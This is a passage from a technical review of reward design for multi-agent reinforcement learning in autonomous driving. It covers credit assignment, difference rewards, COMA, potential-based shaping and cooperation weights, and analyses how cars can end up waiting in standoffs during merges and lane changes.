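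### Has anyone seen a lazy car?

*From Multi-agent to Multi-robot* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes the nearest case in driving. The researchers trained simulated robots to change lanes around a stationary one, with a shared reward for distance travelled and a penalty for collisions. Robots that learned independently with DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with neural networks, had a collision rate of about 0.02 after 8,000 episodes but never changed lane. When the researchers watched the simulation, they saw that the robot that should have changed lane was driving at minimum speed, so it never reached the stationary robot within the 18 steps of an episode.

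Value decomposition reached a similarly low collision rate in the same simulation. On physical robots, its policy completed the lane change in 80 per cent of runs and collided in the other 20 per cent. A safe lane change was therefore possible from at least some of the starting positions, and the DQN robots fit the definition of degenerate cooperation well.

Both methods were built on DQN, explored in the same way and used the same team reward, so the comparison suggests that a shared reward need not make a car wait if the algorithm can separate the cars' contributions. But Liang and colleagues did not train the DQN robots on individual rewards, so it is unclear whether sharing the reward caused the waiting. The reward also had no term for changing lane.

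On the physical robots, the waiting policy led to a collision in every run. Liang and colleagues attribute the collisions to another robot's failure to slow down.

Other driving papers assume that the problem exists. In *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023) write that laziness significantly hinders the training of good agents, but they cite earlier work for this claim and do not measure how much each of their own agents contributes.

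### Rewards from nearby cars only

The simplest remedy is to leave distant cars out of the average. Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, gave each car the average reward of itself and its neighbours:

reward for car i = (1 / |νᵢ|) × Σ rⱼ, over the cars j in νᵢ

where νᵢ is the set containing car i and its neighbours. They compared this with an average over all the learning cars, training each version three times for about 20,000 episodes. With up to four learning cars, both versions worked, though the local reward learned faster and scored higher. With four to six, the cars trained on the global average ended with a negative score.

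Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment. The result fits the calculation above, but the size of the effect is surprising, because by the formula, averaging over six cars instead of three requires only two and a half times as many episodes. The collision penalty of 200 may have caused much of the noise. We also can't tell from a negative score whether the cars waited or crashed, since the reward penalised both.

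A higher collision penalty did not stop the traffic in their tests. With the local reward in medium traffic, raising the penalty from 100 to 10,000 lowered the average speed only from 24.1 to 23.6 metres per second.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares the team's result with what it would have been without the agent's action:

Dᵢ = R(s, a₁, …, a_N) − R(s, the same actions, but with aᵢ replaced by a default)

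*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the difference reward, Dᵢ, to Wolpert and Tumer and describes a version that subtracts the reward the team would have received without the agent. Because the subtracted term does not depend on what the agent actually did, any change in the agent's action that raises Dᵢ also raises the team reward.

In the ten-car example, let R be the total reward and the default be staying on the ramp. If the other cars earn 45, car one receives 55 − 45 = 10 for merging and 0 for waiting. Car one receives the same rewards if the others earn 90 or nothing, so variation in their earnings adds no noise to its reward.

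A waiting car's difference reward depends heavily on the default used for comparison. Suppose car one blocks the ramp and lowers the rewards of two cars behind it by 3 each. If the default is waiting, car one's difference reward is still 0. If the comparison instead removes car one from the road, the cars behind get through and its difference reward is −6, which penalises it for blocking them.

Foerster and colleagues point out that the right default is often unclear. The method also needs either a simulator that can run the alternative for every agent or a learned estimate of the reward.

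### Counterfactual baselines

Foerster and colleagues designed COMA to avoid choosing a default. During training, a central critic sees the full state and all the agents' actions and estimates the team's future reward, Q. COMA then calculates an advantage for each agent:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, the same actions, but with aᵢ replaced by a′ᵢ)

The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which is the average value of agent i's possible actions, weighted by their probability under its policy πᵢ, with the other agents' actions held fixed. After training, the agents drive without the critic.

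In the two-car game, suppose car one changes lane half the time and car two has made room. Changing lane is worth 10 and slowing is worth 1, so the baseline is 5.5. The advantage of changing lane is 4.5, and that of slowing is −4.5. If car two has held its speed, changing lane is worth −30 and slowing is worth 2, so the baseline is −14 and the advantage of changing lane is −16.

The baseline and a difference reward both reduce noise from the other cars, but neither removes the standoff in the two-car game. With the baseline, if car two makes room half the time, the average advantage of changing lane is (4.5 − 16)/2 = −5.75, so training still teaches car one to slow down. A difference reward with slowing as the default gives 9 for a successful lane change and −32 for a crash, so changing lane is still better than slowing down only if car two makes room more than 78 per cent of the time.

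In the strategy game *StarCraft*, COMA significantly outperformed other multi-agent methods of the same type, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that had information about the whole battlefield. Its results in driving are mixed. In the CM3 experiments, its cars drove straight on. On Liang and colleagues' physical robots, it completed the lane change in 65 per cent of runs, less often than value decomposition did.

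The baseline's accuracy depends on the critic's. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) notes that the critic's accuracy in a given state depends on the agent having tried every action there often enough. A car that has almost stopped trying to merge does not meet this condition.

Teng and colleagues assign credit for the team's success separately from blame for risk. Their method shapes each car's reward by its causal contribution, which combines its influence on other cars' behaviour with the benefit to the team. It uses a separate measure of the car's responsibility for avoidable risk to determine how strongly, and in which direction, to correct its policy. A car could therefore receive credit for helping with a merge without being blamed for a near miss that another car caused.

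### Potential-based credit in vehicle testing

Ayvaz and colleagues use credit assignment for almost the opposite purpose. They train cars to cause accidents that expose faults in an autonomous vehicle under test. Each learning car gets a reward of 1 if the front of the tested vehicle hits it and −1 if it collides with another learning car. The team reward is the sum of these rewards over all the learning cars.

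To this they add potential-based shaping, a reward equal to the discounted change in a score assigned to states. The score V₋ᵢ(s) is the discounted reward the other cars would collect from state s onwards if car i vanished. With signs rearranged, the reward for car i becomes

R + γ × [αV₋ᵢ(s′) − V₋ᵢ(s)]

where s′ is the next state, α is the discount factor and γ is the weight of the shaping term. If car i forces the tested vehicle into the path of another learning car, the others' prospects improve and car i receives credit at once. If the others were about to cause the crash anyway, the subtraction reduces its share. Calculating V₋ᵢ exactly would require a simulation without car i from every state, so Ayvaz and colleagues train a second network to estimate it.

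Ayvaz and colleagues tested each set of trained cars from 10,000 random starting positions, giving one point for each crash with the tested vehicle and subtracting two for each crash between learning cars. With the shaping weight at 1, many of the trained agents scored around 5,800, while the rest scored close to cars trained only on their own rewards. They call this a mild win and acknowledge that performance varied. The method also largely outperformed an unshaped team reward.

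This is evidence that finer credit assignment can help cars act together, but weak evidence about merging, because these tests give an idle car no reward for safety and have no heavy collision penalty to discourage it from acting.

### Individual rewards have inefficient outcomes too

Giving each car only its own reward removes the noise, but it also removes the car's reason to help others. In the CM3 experiments, independent learners with individual rewards also failed to change lanes.

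Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, ask how much worse the outcome can be when each driver minimises only its own cost. They measure this with the price of anarchy:

price of anarchy = total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium / lowest possible total cost

A value of 1 means that selfish driving adds no extra cost. Each driver's cost combines a personal part, such as time or harsh acceleration, with a part for being close to other cars. To calculate a bound, Zanardi and colleagues divide the road into cells in space and time. Drivers compete for these cells, and the cost of using a cell rises with the number of cars that use it. Larger zones around each car represent the cost of coming close without touching.

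The bound is 2.5 if the cost of a cell rises in proportion to the number of cars using it, and about 9.6 if the cost rises with the square of that number. Personal costs lower the bound because they do not depend on other drivers. In the proportional case, it falls to 1.6 if every driver's personal cost is at least as large as the cost of being near others.

Zanardi and colleagues then trained two to four cars in SMARTS, using individual rewards that included a cost for every step and a bonus for arriving. Different training runs produced different "driving cultures", in which the cars gave way in different orders. They compared the worst of these outcomes with the best policy they found, including those from central training:

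| Cars | Intersection | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.27 |

Selfish training thus led to costs up to 41 per cent higher than those of the best policy found. Zanardi and colleagues consider this quite efficient but acknowledge that the true ratios may be higher because they could not find every equilibrium.

These results do not rule out standoffs. The bound assumes that drivers commit to whole trajectories in advance and have reached an equilibrium. Two cars that both wait forever at a crossing would not usually be in equilibrium, since either would gain by going while the other waited, but learning cars may fail to discover this. The experiments also include only training runs that settled on stable policies, and they report no completion rates.

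### Mixing individual and team rewards

Designers can keep a car's own result prominent and still reward it for helping the group. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026), a method for crossing intersections, adds one shared term for queues and traffic flow to seven terms for the individual car. Orłowski (2023), in *Applications of reinforcement learning methodologies to autonomous driving*, blends the two with a parameter τ, called team spirit:

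reward for car i = (1 − τ)rᵢ + τr̄

where rᵢ is the car's own reward and r̄ is the team's average. Later work on cooperation weights adjusts more finely how much others' progress counts.

Training did not converge with τ at 1 but did with τ at 0.5. Orłowski attributes the failure to the weak relationship between a car's behaviour and its reward. In the ten-car example, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the signal from 1 to 5.5 and halves the noise from 1.5 to 0.75, so the signal-to-noise ratio is eleven times higher.

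Orłowski's cars all used the same policy and trained at a bottleneck with two cars, on a road narrowing from two lanes to one, and at a crossroads with up to ten cars. In the first experiments, each car received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise. The cars learned to cooperate in all three settings, but took longest at the bottleneck. Orłowski thinks this was probably because they could so easily block each other there.

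He then made the reward depend on average speed and tested reward sharing, but only at the crossroads. The results come from 10,000 test episodes:

| | Own arrival only | Own speed | Half own, half team speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal (%) | 99.5 | 96.9 | 97.65 |
| Hit another car (%) | 0.32 | 2.73 | 2.16 |
| Hit an obstacle (%) | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Average speed (m/s) | 1.90 | 2.57 | 2.58 |

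Sharing the reward helped more cars reach their goals and reduced collisions compared with the individual speed reward. It also raised speeds when more than five cars were present, but lowered them in lighter traffic. The simplest individual reward still brought the most cars to their goals. It had no collision penalty and gave no reward for waiting, so its break-even risk was 100 per cent. A car could wait for a safer moment, but it gained nothing by waiting indefinitely.

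In all three columns, nearly every car either arrived or collided, so there were almost no standoffs to prevent. The improvement from sharing the reward therefore came from fewer collisions.

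## Rewards for progress, deadlines and completed manoeuvres

A reward for arrival alone, like Orłowski's simplest one, gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from until it first arrives. Most designers therefore add terms that reward progress along the way or penalise delay.

A car can avoid a lane change by stopping or by driving on in the wrong lane, and common reward terms differ in which of these they discourage. Suppose a car's goal is 100 metres ahead and one lane (3.5 metres) to the side. At its top speed of 10 metres per second, the car needs 100 steps of 0.1 seconds to reach the goal, and the simulator stops after 300 steps. The table compares the undiscounted totals for a car that changes lane halfway, a car that drives past the goal in its original lane, which ends its run, and a car that never moves.

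| Term | Reward | Changes lane | Drives past | Stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | speed ÷ top speed, each step | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Distance | metres closer to the goal, each step | 100 | 97 | 0 |
| Time cost | −1 each step | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Time-out penalty | −D at step 300 | 0 | 0 | −D |
| Completion bonus | B at the goal | B | 0 | 0 |
| Target lane | 1 for each step in the target lane | 50 | 0 | 0 |

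The first four terms discourage standing still, but only the last two do much to distinguish a car that changes lane from one that drives straight on. In the CM3 experiments, for example, a heavy time-out penalty did not stop COMA's cars from driving straight on.

### Speed

The details of a speed reward matter most at low speeds. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) trained one car on a simulated four-lane motorway among cars that followed fixed rules. They first rewarded it for every second it kept a positive speed. The car learned to avoid collisions but became too conservative. Under that reward, a car moving at walking pace receives as much reward as one driving at the speed limit, so if driving faster adds any risk of a crash, driving slowly is the better choice.

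Srinivasan and colleagues replaced this term with a high-speed reward, which gave the car 0.5 for accelerating or driving at top speed and nothing for slowing down or driving slowly. A collision subtracted 1. They report that the change removed the excessive caution and encouraged the car to overtake. When they set the high-speed reward much higher, the car only accelerated and soon crashed. They give no speeds or collision rates for either version, and the car had no required manoeuvre, so their experience is a useful warning but not a measured case of degenerate cooperation.

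A penalty for a speed of exactly zero has the same loophole, because a car can avoid it by creeping forward. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found such penalties in published work. They also found that designers often set the desired speed to the speed limit, whatever the traffic or weather, which penalises a car in a jam for a delay it cannot avoid.

One way to close the creeping loophole is to make the reward negative below a threshold. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LA-RL*, use a small language model to choose a car's lane on a motorway, and their speed reward is

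(v − 20) / 10

where v is the speed in metres per second. Before scaling, a car creeping at 1 metre per second loses 1.9 at each step, while one driving at 30 gains 1. A car that follows slower traffic at 20 metres per second neither gains nor loses.

One of the methods that Shu and colleagues compared with their own behaved much like that last car. In light traffic, it succeeded in 94 per cent of its 60-second runs, at an average of 20 metres per second, but changed lane only 0.06 times per run. They describe this as passive car-following. The tests required no lane changes, so the car did not fail at its task, but a similar policy would miss an exit in another lane.

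### Distance to the goal

A distance reward is usually the reduction in distance since the previous step:

rₜ = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ

Without discounting, the total reward is the starting distance to the goal minus the final distance. A car cannot increase this total by driving in circles, as it could if it were rewarded for speed or distance travelled. Abouelazm and colleagues warn in their review that a car can also earn many such rewards while heading away from its goal. They recommend measuring progress along the road, because a straight line to the destination may not follow the road.

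Measuring progress along the road still does not guarantee a lane change. In the example above, the car that never changed lane collected 97 per cent of the distance reward, because nearly all of the distance was straight ahead. Rewards for the approach also do not affect whether a car merges. A car that has driven 300 metres to the end of a ramp keeps the reward for those metres whether it merges or waits, so only the reward for the road beyond gives it a reason to merge. The same is true of the milestone rewards that the review found in one paper, which a car received after 40 and 60 per cent of its route.

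Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, tested a distance reward with and without other terms. They trained a car to cross intersections without traffic lights, among vehicles it did not control and stationary obstacles. At each step, the progress reward is

distance travelled towards the goal / (top speed × length of the step)

which lies between 0 and 1. Arriving earns 50, or 25 if the car is too far from the centre of its lane. A collision costs between 25 and 50, depending on the car's speed, and leaving the road costs 50.

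They gave progress a high weight because they expected that, with a low weight, a car would learn to stay still. A run that exceeds the time limit ends without a penalty, since a car at an intersection sometimes has to wait for others to pass.

They compared three versions of the reward. The basic version covers progress and traffic rules. The second adds terms for speed, lane position and comfort. The full version also penalises risk, calculated from the distances between vehicles and how soon they could collide. These are the results, in per cent of runs, for medium and maximum traffic density:

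| Reward | Density | Success | Collision | Off road | Time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.5 | 34.2 | 42.5 | 23.2 | 0.1 |
| With style and comfort | 0.5 | 64.0 | 35.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Full | 0.5 | 73.1 | 19.6 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Basic | 1.0 | 21.2 | 61.9 | 16.7 | 0.2 |
| With style and comfort | 1.0 | 36.3 | 62.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Full | 1.0 | 48.4 | 38.8 | 12.8 | 0.0 |

Time-outs were rare even though they carried no penalty. Nearly all failures were crashes or departures from the road, as the size of the rewards would suggest. If waiting earns 0, arriving earns 50 and a full-speed crash earns −50, an agent can expect more reward from going than from waiting whenever its risk of crashing is below 50 per cent, even before counting any progress reward.

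More surprisingly, the risk penalty did not lead to waiting. Compared with the second version, it cut the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points across the three densities tested, and time-outs fell to zero. A reward can therefore make a car more careful without making it stop, at least when the car is the only learner. The result is little evidence of what happens when several cars learn to yield to one another, and even with the full reward, the collision rate was far too high for real roads.

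### Time costs and deadlines

A time cost subtracts c at every step until the run ends. Both waiting and merging take time, so only the difference discourages waiting. Let T be the number of steps a waiting car spends before the run ends, and Tₘ the number a successful merge takes. If a crash would happen at once, attempting the merge pays when

p < (B + c(T − Tₘ)) / (B + C − cTₘ)

With B = 1,000, C = 100,000, T = 250 and Tₘ = 50, a time penalty of 20 per step raises the break-even risk from 0.99 per cent to 5 per cent. An agent that waits for the whole run then receives a total time penalty of 5,000.

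The danger, as with the step penalties described earlier, is that a crash ends the penalty for waiting. In both papers, Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of a car that drives into an obstacle blocking its only route instead of waiting. At 20 per step, the waiting penalty would take 5,000 steps, or more than eight minutes at ten decisions a second, to reach the collision penalty of 100,000.

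A time-out penalty D costs the car nothing until the deadline. With T steps left, a waiting car's expected return is

W = −γᵀD

Because of discounting, the deadline penalty D deters waiting only weakly at first but very strongly near the end. For the beginner that crashes in 5 per cent of its attempts, W must be below −4,050, as calculated earlier. If the deadline is 250 steps away and γ is 0.99, D has to be about 50,000. Just before the deadline, almost the full 50,000 counts, and the break-even risk is about 50 per cent. A penalty large enough to make the beginner try early would also make it force its way into almost any gap at the last moment. A constant time penalty discourages waiting more evenly throughout the episode.

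### Completing the manoeuvre and holding the lane

The completion bonus is B in the break-even formula. Raising it makes waiting less attractive without penalising a car for a delay it cannot avoid, but it also makes the car accept more risk. With C = 100,000 and W = 0, the break-even risk is 0.99 per cent for a bonus of 1,000, 9.1 per cent for 10,000 and 50 per cent for 100,000.

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, combine a completion bonus with a small reward for being in the target lane. A broken-down vehicle blocks the car's lane, and the car must move into the neighbouring lane, where the gaps are only about 2 metres long. Every half second, it chooses whether to change lane and whether to aim for 0, 3 or 5 metres per second. The reward consists of

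- −1 for a collision;
- −0.001 times the difference between actual and desired speed;
- 0.01 for being in the target lane;
- 1 for passing the blocked vehicle.

A run counts as a time-out if the car stays in its original lane for more than 40 seconds, and as a success if it changes lanes and stays in the new lane for 5 seconds. The reward does not include a penalty for time-outs, which are used only to measure performance.

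This reward penalises waiting only slightly. If the desired speed is 5 metres per second and the terms apply once per decision, a stationary car loses 0.005 each time, or 0.4 over 40 seconds. The bonus of 1 is therefore the main reason to merge, while the lane reward encourages merging early, adding 0.2 if the car merges ten seconds sooner.

The lane reward has a loophole: a car that stops in the target lane still gains a net 0.005 at each decision. This hardly matters here, because the car would have to stay stopped for 100 seconds to gain as much reward as it gets for passing the blocked vehicle. With a larger lane reward or a smaller completion bonus, the car might merge and then block the road.

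Bouton and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination of policy and traffic. The policies that learned to merge succeeded in more than 90 per cent of runs in every kind of traffic tested, and timed out less often than a driver following hand-written rules, but their collision rate was above 2 per cent. The success rate is good evidence that cars can learn to merge in dense traffic without a time-out penalty. The experiments do not show which reward term was responsible, because they varied the training traffic but not the reward.

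Rewarding the act of changing lane is riskier than rewarding time in the right lane, because a car can collect the reward repeatedly by moving back and forth. Shu and colleagues give a car 0.4 for each lane change, but make this reward negative if the changes become too frequent. They also reward overtaking. When they replaced their whole reward with the simulator's standard one, the results were mixed:

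| Lanes, traffic density | Success, own reward | Success, standard | Lane changes, own reward | Lane changes, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2.0 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 5, 2.5 | 92.5% | 85.0% | 9.2 | 12.6 |
| 5, 3.0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 12.5 |

On the five-lane roads, cars trained with the lane-change reward changed lanes less often than those trained without it. Other reward terms also differed between the two groups, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the lane-change reward.

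Cars can also change lanes endlessly without such a reward. Srinivasan and colleagues found that their car kept switching between lanes once it had learned that they were empty. They stopped this by adding a reward of 0.3 for every step in the rightmost lane.

### PHASE and the pull towards the goal

The motorway system of Qiu and colleagues, called PHASE, combines most of these terms. It uses self-play to train cars and articulated lorries, each with its own goal and target speed. Reaching the goal earns 3.3, and each metre per second of deviation from the target speed costs 0.07 per step. Another penalty, which they call the alignment term, grows as the goal gets nearer:

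alignment = heading error × clip(1 − d / 5v, 0, 1)

Here d is the distance to the goal, v is the speed, and "clip" keeps the factor between 0 and 1. The factor is zero until the car is five seconds from its goal. At 25 metres per second, it starts to rise at 125 metres, reaches a half at 62.5 metres and is 1 at the goal. Its weight in the reward is 0.09. Qiu and colleagues designed it to encourage timely lane changes and prevent abrupt last-moment corrections.

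Under this formula, a car can reduce its alignment penalty by slowing down. At 50 metres from the goal, the factor is 0.6 for a car driving at 25 metres per second but 0 for one driving at 10. The formula therefore tolerates larger heading errors from slower cars at the same distance, although Qiu and colleagues write that the design prevents them. Braking would still not be worthwhile, because a car with a target speed of 25 that slows to 10 would incur a speed penalty of 1.05 per step, far more than the alignment penalty it could avoid.

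PHASE also ends a car's run if it drives past its goal, with a penalty of 8.3 times the car's remaining distance from the goal. If that distance is in metres, a car that misses its goal by one lane loses about 29. A car that stops short of the goal to avoid this penalty loses 1.75 per step if its target speed is 25, so after 17 steps it has lost more than it would have by driving past. The reward therefore discourages both ways of avoiding the lane change. Only 0.7 per cent of cars in the tests collided with another vehicle, although the reward might also encourage cars to force their way across, since the car at fault in a collision loses only 1 at the start of training.

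Early in training, the cars also receive a progress reward, which is 0.25 times

clip((dₜ₋₁ − 1.01dₜ) / v × ψ, −0.5, 0.5)

where ψ is a factor that depends on the distance. The 1.01 means that a car 100 metres from its goal must get at least 1 metre closer in a step to avoid a loss. Dividing by speed stops faster cars from earning more merely because they cover more ground.

As training continues, this reward fades to zero, while the penalties for collisions, leaving the road and missing the goal rise to 2.69 times their original size. The conditions for the arrival bonus also become stricter. Early in training, a car can earn the bonus with a clumsy lane change, but by the end, a car that arrives at the wrong speed and in the wrong direction receives only 1 per cent of it.

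Without this gradual schedule, the share of cars that reached their goals fell from 96.8 to 85.5 per cent, and collisions with the road edge rose from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The share that neither arrived nor collided was at least 4.4 per cent without the schedule and at least 1.3 per cent with it. These figures support changing the training conditions in stages, but they do not show how much the progress reward contributed, because the schedule also makes the traffic denser and lane changes more frequent.

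### Potential-based shaping

All the terms so far can change which policy is best, sometimes in ways the designer did not intend. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁))

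Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, so the sum telescopes to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the car's starting state, so it changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this for a single agent. It also proved that no other kind of reward for moving between states offers the same guarantee in every task. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would have to know something about that task to be sure.

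Shaping changes the returns for merging, crashing and waiting by the same −Φ(s₀), so it leaves the break-even risk, (B − W) / (B + C), unchanged. If waiting was the best choice before shaping, it still is. Shaping can only help a car find a policy that already has a higher return under the original reward.

The rewards at individual steps can look odd because a car can receive a positive reward for standing still. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and γ = 0.99. A car standing 100 metres away receives 100 − 99 = 1 per step, while a car that gets 1.6 metres closer receives about 2.6. The moving car receives more per step but stops receiving rewards when it arrives, and the discounted total is 100 for both.

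The guarantee can fail at a time limit. Suppose the potential rises from 0 at the start of a ramp to 5 at its end. If the simulator stops the run while a car is waiting at the end of the ramp, the car keeps γᵀ × 5, which rewards it for waiting there. To prevent this, the designer must set the potential to zero whenever a run truly ends, so that the last step cancels the reward. This correction is unnecessary if the learning algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption and keeps its estimate of future reward.

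A target-lane reward can take this form too. If every state in the target lane has a potential of k and all other states have a potential of zero, a car gains γk on entering the lane and loses k on leaving it, so it cannot gain reward by moving back and forth. PHASE's progress reward resembles potential-based shaping with minus the distance as the potential, but the factor of 1.01, the clipping and the division by speed prevent it from being an exact case. Because the reward is faded out, it no longer affects which policy is best once training ends.

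### The same guarantee with several learners

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to many agents. They hold the policies of all agents but one fixed. For any run that follows, the remaining agent's return with shaping is

U − Φ(s₀)

where U is its return without shaping. A policy that was its best response to the others therefore remains so, and no other policy becomes better. Since this is true of every agent, the Nash equilibria are exactly the same as before, however many of the agents receive shaping.

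In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) reached the same result by a different proof, in which each agent can have its own potential. They also proved the converse, that an added reward of any other form may change the equilibria of some game.

The drawback of this guarantee for a group of cars is that shaping cannot remove an existing equilibrium standoff, just as it cannot create a new one. In the two-car game, each car makes one choice and the run ends, so shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to all four payoffs. Changing lane is still worthwhile for car one only if car two makes room more than 78 per cent of the time.

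Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach when a task has several stages. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a two-agent game with a shared payoff. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which earns 9, and a second stage, where the agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 otherwise. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action.

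The experiment compared three groups of Q-learning agents, each trained 100 times for 100,000 episodes. The first group received no reward shaping. The second had potentials of 5 at the start, 10 at the second stage and 15 for matching. The third had the same potentials, except that the 15 was for failing to match.

| Shaping | Reached the payoff of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Higher potential for matching | 100% |
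| Higher potential for failing to match | 0% |

The agents with the misleading potentials did not learn to mismatch, because that was not an equilibrium. They all settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, whereas the unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle. When Devlin and Kudenko instead gave ordinary bonuses of 10 for reaching the second stage and 30 for failing to match, the agents did learn to mismatch, because mismatching then earned 30 in total and matching only 20.

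The potentials influenced the outcome without changing the equilibria because they affected which actions the agents tried. Devlin and Kudenko prove that for Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to adding each state's potential to the initial value estimates of its actions. An agent that begins with a high estimate for the second stage goes there more often, which gives both agents more practice at matching.

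For a merge, this suggests giving a higher potential to states in which a gap has opened beside the ramp car, so that the cars try the manoeuvre often enough to learn it. A potential that rises only with the distance between cars could discourage the manoeuvre and lead to a standoff. None of these studies tested either potential on cars.

Later work made the method easier to apply. *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts it to neural networks and continuous actions. In a paper co-written by Tumer, the potential is the counterfactual term from a difference reward, so designers don't need special knowledge of the task to choose a potential.

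### An ordinary cost on slowing

Unlike shaping, an ordinary penalty can change the two-car game. Suppose both cars lose d whenever car one slows:

| | Car two makes room | Car two holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Car one changes lane** | 10 | −30 |
| **Car one slows** | 1 − d | 2 − d |

The cost lowers car one's average payoff for slowing to 2 − q − d, where q is again the probability that car two makes room. Changing lane is now better when

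q > (32 − d) / 41

With d = 12, the threshold falls from 78 per cent to 20/41, or about 49 per cent. If car two has learned nothing yet and makes room half the time, car one's expected reward is −10 for changing lane and −10.5 for slowing, so it now prefers to change lane.

However, the standoff remains an equilibrium. If car one slows and car two holds its speed, each receives −10. If car one changed lane alone, they would crash and receive −30. To remove this equilibrium, 2 − d must be less than −30, so d must be more than 32, which would make slowing worse than a crash.

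At d = 12, cars with accurate estimates still need to explore enough to leave the standoff. The penalty removes the upper limit of 44 per cent on the exploration rate ε, but the lower limit of 4.9 per cent remains because the penalty does not affect car two's choice.

A completion bonus can lower car one's threshold in a similar way. If a successful lane change earns b more, the threshold becomes

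32 / (41 + b)

A bonus of 23 brings it to exactly one half. No bonus is large enough to remove the standoff, because a car that changes lane alone still crashes and never receives the bonus.

Both remedies work by making car one accept a greater risk of a crash. A penalty of 12 for slowing raises the maximum risk it accepts from 22 to 51 per cent. Like the optimism of hysteretic learning, this suits training in which car two can learn to make room. With a human driver who makes room only half the time, half of car one's attempts would end in a crash.

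## Making cars value, or pay for, one another's progress

Penalties for slowing and bonuses for merging change what a car gains from its own driving. Designers can also let a car gain from another's driving, either by counting the other's progress in its reward or by letting the cars transfer reward to one another. Researchers developed these methods mainly to overcome selfishness, where a car refuses to make room because yielding would delay it. In a standoff, both cars are already yielding, so making them more willing to yield may only prolong the standoff.

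### Two cars on a narrow road

*Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios* (Killing, Villaflor and Dolan, 2021) simulates a residential street where parked cars leave room for only one vehicle at a time. Two cars approach from opposite ends, and one has to pull into a gap at the kerb to let the other by. They cannot communicate, and neither has priority. Every 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, a car chooses whether to follow the shared lane at 8 metres per second, pull over or stop where it is.

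A cooperation weight c, between 0 and 0.5, sets how much the other car's speed counts. When the cars are less than 80 metres apart, the reward is

((1 − c) × own speed + c × other car's speed) / 10

At greater distances, only the car's own speed counts. A car receives a reward of 8 for getting through and a penalty of 3 for running out of time. The penalty for a crash is the car's speed in metres per second or 3, whichever is larger. The cars trained in self-play, each with a random weight that the other could not observe.

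Waiting until time runs out therefore brings the same penalty as a crash at 3 metres per second or less. Leaving aside the speed rewards, a car that would crash only at such low speeds loses nothing by trying to get through. Even if it would crash at 8 metres per second, its break-even risk is (8 + 3)/(8 + 8), or 69 per cent. This penalty for waiting discourages it at any value of c.

The weight itself rewards a car for yielding only while the other car is moving, so it never rewards a standoff. With c at 0.5, a car that stops in a gap while the other passes at 8 metres per second receives 0.4 each time the speed reward applies, compared with nothing when c is 0.

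The trained cars succeeded 99.09 per cent of the time on average. Killing and colleagues compared them with two rule-based drivers. One pulled into the next free gap once the oncoming car was within 90 metres, and succeeded 89.10 per cent of the time. The other projected both cars' movements forward and headed for the farthest gap it could safely reach, and succeeded 96.40 per cent of the time. Among the trained cars, journeys took longer as c increased, because the more cooperative cars drove with more anticipation. The best policy succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time with its own c at 0.3, whatever the other car's c.

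Most of the rule-based drivers' failures came from starting positions that were nearly mirror images, where both cars had the same options. The trained cars could settle which went first even when they had the same policy and the same weight. Killing and colleagues think the cars did this by observing small details of each other's movements. The irregular timing of decisions may also have helped, since one car often chose before the other.

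These results show that cars with cooperation weights can avoid standoffs, but they do not show that the weights were the reason. All the learning methods used the same reward, and ordinary deep Q-learning reached 97.30 per cent. Part of the success therefore came from the algorithm, which gave the critic access to the other car's cooperation weight and controls during training. Killing and colleagues also do not separate the failures into crashes and time-outs, so the rule-based drivers may have got stuck or collided.

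### How a larger weight can prolong a standoff

A small weight is enough to overcome a selfish refusal. Suppose a main-road car loses 1 by making room and the ramp car gains 10 by merging. The main-road car does better by making room if

−(1 − c) + 10c > 0

which is true when c is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

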